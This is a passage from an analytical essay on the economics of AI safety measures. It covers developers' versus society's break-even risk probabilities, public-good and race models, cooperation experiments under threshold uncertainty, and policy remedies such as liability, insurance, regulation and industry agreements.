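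## What happens to the ranking when costs and benefits fall on different people?

When criminals misuse an AI model, their victims bear most of the losses, while the developer pays for the safeguards. The four-measure example left this out by counting the whole $100 billion loss as the company's own. In the MIT-led survey, experts gave developers much of the responsibility for AI risks but rated users and the public as the most vulnerable.

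Suppose instead that the developer would bear 2% of the loss, or $2 billion, through lawsuits, departing customers and a lower share price. It still pays the full cost of each measure and keeps all the co-benefits. Its break-even probability is then:

**Developer's p\* = (C − B) / (2% × e × L)**

| Measure | Break-even probability for society | For the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent testing | Pays at any probability | Pays at any probability |
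| Incident reporting | 0.06% | 3% |
| Protecting model weights | 0.8% | 40% |
| Delaying a release | 3.3% | Over 100% |

For the delay, the formula gives 167%, so no risk estimate could justify it to a company that cared only about its own profits.

Bearing only 2% of the loss has the same effect on the calculation as cutting the probability to 2% of its value. A developer that puts the annual risk at 5%, the most worried adviser's estimate, should therefore make the same choices as a society that puts it at 0.1%, the middle adviser's estimate. If the middle adviser came to accept the 5% estimate, the developer would only then start to act as society should have acted at 0.1%.

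The decision rules also no longer disagree for this developer. Agent testing has the best result in all three of the advisers' cases, so it ranks first under expected value, maximin and minimax regret. Weight protection ranks above testing only if the annual risk is above 57%.

The result also depends on who receives the co-benefits. The $2 million gain from incident reporting may go to rivals, who learn from the developer's failure without having one themselves. If so, the developer's break-even probability rises from 3% to 5%, while society's stays at 0.06%.

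A delay costs the developer more than it costs society, because customers spend some of the $1 billion with competitors instead. If competitors gain $700 million, society loses only $300 million, and its break-even probability falls from 3.3% to 1%. But those competitors are still releasing models that could cause the harm. If the delay therefore removes 15% of the risk instead of 30%, society's break-even probability rises to 2%.

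The developer's true share of the loss varies greatly with the type of harm. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer can cancel the contract and sue, so the developer bears much of that loss. It would probably bear far less of the loss from an epidemic. People who run AI companies care about more than profit, as Anthropic's training delay suggests, so the calculation describes the financial pressure on them but doesn't predict what they will do.

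### Safety as a public good

A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good, like cleaner air. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company pays for its safety measures out of its own profits but cannot capture all the benefits. It can also benefit from other companies' precautions without taking any, which economists call *free-riding*. If enough companies do this, they all end up with less safety than they would have been willing to pay for together.

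A *club good* can also serve many users at once, but its owners can exclude outsiders. Some safety measures produce club goods. For example, companies could share a list of newly discovered attacks on AI models only with those that contribute to it, which would give each company a reason to contribute. When a delay lowers the risk of an epidemic, no company can be excluded from the benefit, so free-riding is probably easier to prevent in information sharing than in delays. But a small developer outside the club would face the same attacks without the list.

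Blomquist's team also discuss cases in which one participant has enough at stake to provide a public good alone. A country that would bear a quarter of the $100 billion loss would break even on weight protection at 3.2%, compared with 40% for the developer. Large states therefore have a much stronger interest in safety than companies. But Blomquist's team warn that great powers acting separately could worsen a race between them. States may also be reluctant to share safety techniques that would improve a rival's AI.

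Mengesha applies the public-good argument to preparing for an AI crisis. Many people would benefit from preparation, but the costs fall on whoever has to slow development, limit a release or keep emergency staff and equipment on standby. Mengesha adds that companies gain bargaining power with regulators and competitors by not publishing the exact conditions under which they would stop. Preparation also needs continuing investment. Without it, a warning system turns into an occasional check that nobody can act on.

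His proposed registry of response plans, described in the previous section, would offset some of these costs. A public authority could reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing power, or the right to bid for government contracts. It could audit companies with weak plans more often and require them to hold more capital.

The bond he proposes would have to be very large to work on purely commercial decision-makers. At an annual risk of 5%, delaying a release would cost the developer in the example a net $970 million. If it had posted a bond smaller than that, it would do better to forfeit it and release the model. Few companies would volunteer to post one that large.

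Mengesha accepts that organisations might file plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, and that companies could influence which scenarios the registry covers. He would still start soon with a basic version, which needs only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. That seems reasonable, because sharing plans takes far fewer resources than carrying them out, and an exercise can show that an organisation isn't prepared to carry out its plan.

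### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Even people who want to cooperate may fail if they don't know how much effort is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15.

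The students first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding, and then decided what to contribute. Some groups knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips, while others knew only that it lay within a range, with every value equally likely.

| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
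| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows because of what one more chip was worth to the person buying it. An expensive chip cost €1 and paid its buyer back €0.05, so it had to be worth at least €0.95 in added safety. Within a range ten chips wide, each extra chip cut the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which was worth €1.50. Within a range twenty chips wide, it cut the chance by a twentieth, worth only €0.75. Barrett and Dannenberg's model gives the widest range at which students should still cooperate:

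**Widest range = loss per person / (cost of a chip − its return to the buyer) = 15 / 0.95 = 15.8 chips**

The group would have done better to keep buying chips even in the last row, because each chip protected all ten members. But each student bore only a tenth of the group's loss and decided based on that share, much as the developer decides based on its 2%.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an earlier experiment with 400 students that looked at uncertainty about the size of the loss. All ten groups that knew the threshold, but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, avoided the loss. None of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold avoided it, and the most successful still had an 80% chance of it. Mengesha cites this work as showing that cooperation collapses when either the threshold or the consequences are uncertain,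 but in the experiments it collapsed only when the threshold was uncertain.

These results suggest that AI developers might cooperate despite disagreeing about how bad a catastrophe would be, if they agreed on the point at which models become dangerous. But the students' possible losses differed only by a factor of two, and people disagree far more about the losses AI could cause. The students also knew that a threshold existed and how likely each possible value was.

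Better warning might help, though perhaps not enough. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a longer game in groups of six. Over ten rounds, each group had to build up a fund to avoid losing 90% of its remaining money. When players knew the target was $120, 90% of groups reached it, but 30% contributed $120 when players knew only that the target was between $0 and $240.

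Halfway through, some of the groups that had started with this wide range received a warning that narrowed it to between $108 and $132. Of these groups, 70% contributed $120, but with only ten groups in each version of the game, the improvement was not statistically significant. Only 20% contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety. A vaguer warning, which narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, made little difference.

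In all these games, everyone who could suffer the loss also had a say in preventing it. That isn't true of an agreement between AI companies. If five developers each bore 2% of the loss and shared the cost of protecting model weights, the group would break even at an annual risk of 8%. That is well below the 40% for one developer acting alone, but still ten times society's figure, because 90% of the loss would fall on people outside the agreement.

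### A race between two developers

A simple model shows how competition adds to the problem. Two developers each choose whether to delay a release. The annual risk is 5%, and each delay removes 15% of that risk. The harm would cost $100 billion, of which each developer would bear 2%. A developer that delays alone loses $1 billion, of which $700 million goes to its rival. If both delay, neither takes the other's customers, and each loses $300 million. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, compared with neither delaying.

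| Choice | Developer A | Developer B | Society, including both developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither delays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A delays | −985 | +715 | +450 |
| Both delay | −270 | −270 | +900 |

Society gains most if both developers delay, but each does best by releasing its model, whatever the other does. The developers would lose money even if both delayed, which makes this worse than a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. With a 2% share of the harm, they would benefit from a joint delay only if the annual risk were above 50%.

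If each bore 25% of the harm, a joint delay would earn each of them $75 million. They would then face a prisoner's dilemma, since either could earn $888 million by breaking the agreement while the other kept it. A binding agreement would help in this case, but at 2% they would have no reason to sign one.

Making a developer bear all the harm wouldn't be enough either. Delaying alone would still cost it a net $250 million, because it would count the $700 million that went to its rival as a loss. A rule that delayed both releases would remove that problem.

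The model assumes that the developers are equally careful. If the rival is less careful, a company that falls behind may reduce the risk by much less than 15%, or even increase it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for no longer promising to pause alone.

### Why the total is not enough

At an annual risk of 5%, protecting model weights has a net value to society of $840 million. The developer loses $140 million and everyone else gains $980 million. The net value would be the same if taxpayers reimbursed the developer. Cost-benefit analysis usually approves a measure if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

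Few people would object to making a rich company pay to reduce a danger it helped create. A measure that leaves poor people worse off is harder to justify. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety requirements could hold back the use of AI against poverty. They add that a few countries make most of the important decisions about advanced AI, while many others only use it.

Suppose a restriction on powerful models would save people in rich countries $100 million in expected harm, but would cost patients in poor countries $60 million because their clinics lose a useful tool. The total is a gain of $40 million. An analyst who thinks a dollar matters more to a poorer person can multiply each group's gains and losses by a weight:

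**Weight = (income of the reference group / income of this group)^η**

If the patients have a quarter of the reference group's income and η is 1, each dollar they lose counts as four. Their $60 million loss then counts as $240 million, and the restriction fails by $140 million. The restriction passes if η is 0, because every dollar then counts equally, and fails once η exceeds about 0.37.

The value of η expresses how much someone cares about a loss to a poorer person, so measuring AI risk can't settle it. Adding up unweighted dollars also involves this judgement, because it sets η to zero. An analyst can at least show what each group gains and loses before adding the figures together, so that readers who would choose another weight can calculate their own total.

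### Making developers bear more of the loss

Governments and companies have proposed several ways to bring developers' incentives closer to society's. The table uses invented amounts to show how each might affect the developer's decision to protect its model weights. Protecting them breaks even for society at 0.8%.

| Remedy | Developer's break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Agreement between five developers to share the cost | 8% |
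| Liability for 20% of the loss | 4% |
| Compulsory insurance covering $20 billion, priced by risk | 4% |
| Legal duty with a certain penalty above $160 million | Pays at any probability |
| Market access worth over $160 million, on condition of compliance | Pays at any probability |
| Voluntary promise with no penalty | 40%, or less if breaking it would damage the company's reputation |

*Liability* makes a company pay for harm it has caused. Its effect depends on more than the wording of the law:

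**Share of the loss that the developer expects to pay = chance that a court holds it liable × share of the loss it could pay**

If the chance is 50% and the developer could pay $40 billion of the $100 billion, its share is 20%. Victims may be unable to prove which model a criminal used, and a bankrupt company cannot pay the rest of the damages. After human extinction, nobody could sue. Liability therefore works best for traceable harms of moderate size, which are also the harms customers are most likely to punish. Liability could also discourage companies from reporting incidents if they feared that victims would use the reports against them in court.

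According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a White House task force is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account. The US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the task force, announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in early February 2027.

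On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that the guidance emphasises continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on what AI can do without approval. It creates no new offence. Because it also covers businesses that buy AI, customers and developers will share the cost of precautions.

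Insurance replaces a possible loss with a regular premium. A developer that insured only its own $2 billion share would pay at least $100 million a year at a risk of 5%. Protecting its weights would cut the risk by a fifth and might save it $20 million in premiums, far less than the $160 million net cost. Insurance therefore changes little unless the law also requires cover for harm to others. With $20 billion of compulsory cover, the saving would be $200 million, enough to pay for the protection.

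This also means that the insurer has to estimate the disputed probability. An insurer that put the risk at 0.1% would reduce the premium by only $4 million, and one that could not estimate it might refuse to sell the policy. Mengesha suggests insurance as an alternative to the bond in his registry, where insurers would face the same difficulty.

### Making every developer pay

Under *mandatory rules*, a developer complies to avoid the penalty, whether or not it believes in the danger. The rules also stop competitors from gaining customers by skipping the same precaution. The government still has to decide whether the measure is worthwhile for society, so it needs to judge whether the risk is above 0.8%.

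Several American states have made some measures compulsory, including California and New York through the laws described earlier. According to Tam's guide, *United States*, California's law has applied since January 2026, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has adopted narrower rules on internal risk reports and whistleblowers. Bipartisan bills in Congress would add audits, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law. Mondaq reports that the British government has hinted at an AI bill but has not published a consultation.

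Critics object that rules protect companies that are already large. A $5 million compliance bill is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 25% for one that earns $20 million. Exempting small developers partly addresses this, and California's main duties apply only to large ones. An exemption protects competition but leaves some risk uncovered, which would matter if a small company could build a dangerous model cheaply.

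Rules in one country also don't bind developers elsewhere. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If losing trade costs a country more than it gains by free-riding, joining is in its interest. LaForge and Orr (2026) propose something similar for AI in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*. Countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, would admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accepted testing before release and independent audits.

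Access to those markets works like a co-benefit for a developer, because its value doesn't depend on the probability of disaster. If access is worth more than the net cost of the safeguards, even a manager who thinks the danger is imaginary should accept the conditions. But the threat of exclusion has to be credible, and countries that excluded a leading model would also hurt their own businesses. LaForge and Orr want these countries to bring a common plan to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, but so far this is only a proposal.

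### Agreements between developers

In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), they are basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Taha, in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*, traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July he called for a federal organisation to test the most powerful systems before release, with the industry paying for experts and computing power.

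Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight and then reportedly planned an authority of their own. The later plan apparently gives the government a smaller role, which weakens the comparison with FINRA. FINRA works under a federal regulator, and most brokers who deal with the public have to join it. A developer could leave a purely voluntary body as soon as a test threatened to delay a release. The authority was still a plan at the end of September.

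Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. His objection applies more strongly to the standards body than to a state law, because the companies that designed the tests could use them to keep a rival's model off the market. Published tests and a governing board with few industry members would reduce that danger.

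The same suspicion applies to the antitrust waiver that Amodei requested in September, which would let competitors coordinate on safety without breaking competition law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep new competitors out.

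Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that several current and former officials think companies can already legally work together on safety. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break competition law. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance. Mills's *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that a bill Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats.

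The 2014 statement doesn't settle whether companies may agree on when to release models or how fast to improve them. Such an agreement is the most likely to need a waiver. It is also the most dangerous to permit, because companies can keep prices high by agreeing to release fewer products. In the two-developer model, a waiver would achieve nothing at a 2% share of the harm, since neither company would want a joint delay. A joint delay that raised both companies' profits at such a low share would be a reason to suspect a cartel.

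*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies again called for tighter controls on 30 November and pointed to their own voluntary pauses. A company that has paused will want its rivals to pause too, whether it cares about safety or market share. The calls are so poor as evidence of motive that critics would do better to look at whom each proposed rule would burden.

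The *White House accord* avoids the antitrust problem because each company mainly promises to supervise itself. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX have signed the one-page document. Each agreed to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee make sure problems are fixed. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism.

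On 3 December the White House announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January as well.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. The accord doesn't increase the developer's share of the loss, so it is most likely to produce measures that companies can afford or that customers already want. Those may well include teams and auditors but don't include a long delay, and none of the four promised layers of control commits a company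 to one.

The accord could still gain some legal force, though only over companies that sign it. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might act against a signatory that advertised its compliance and then ignored the auditors.
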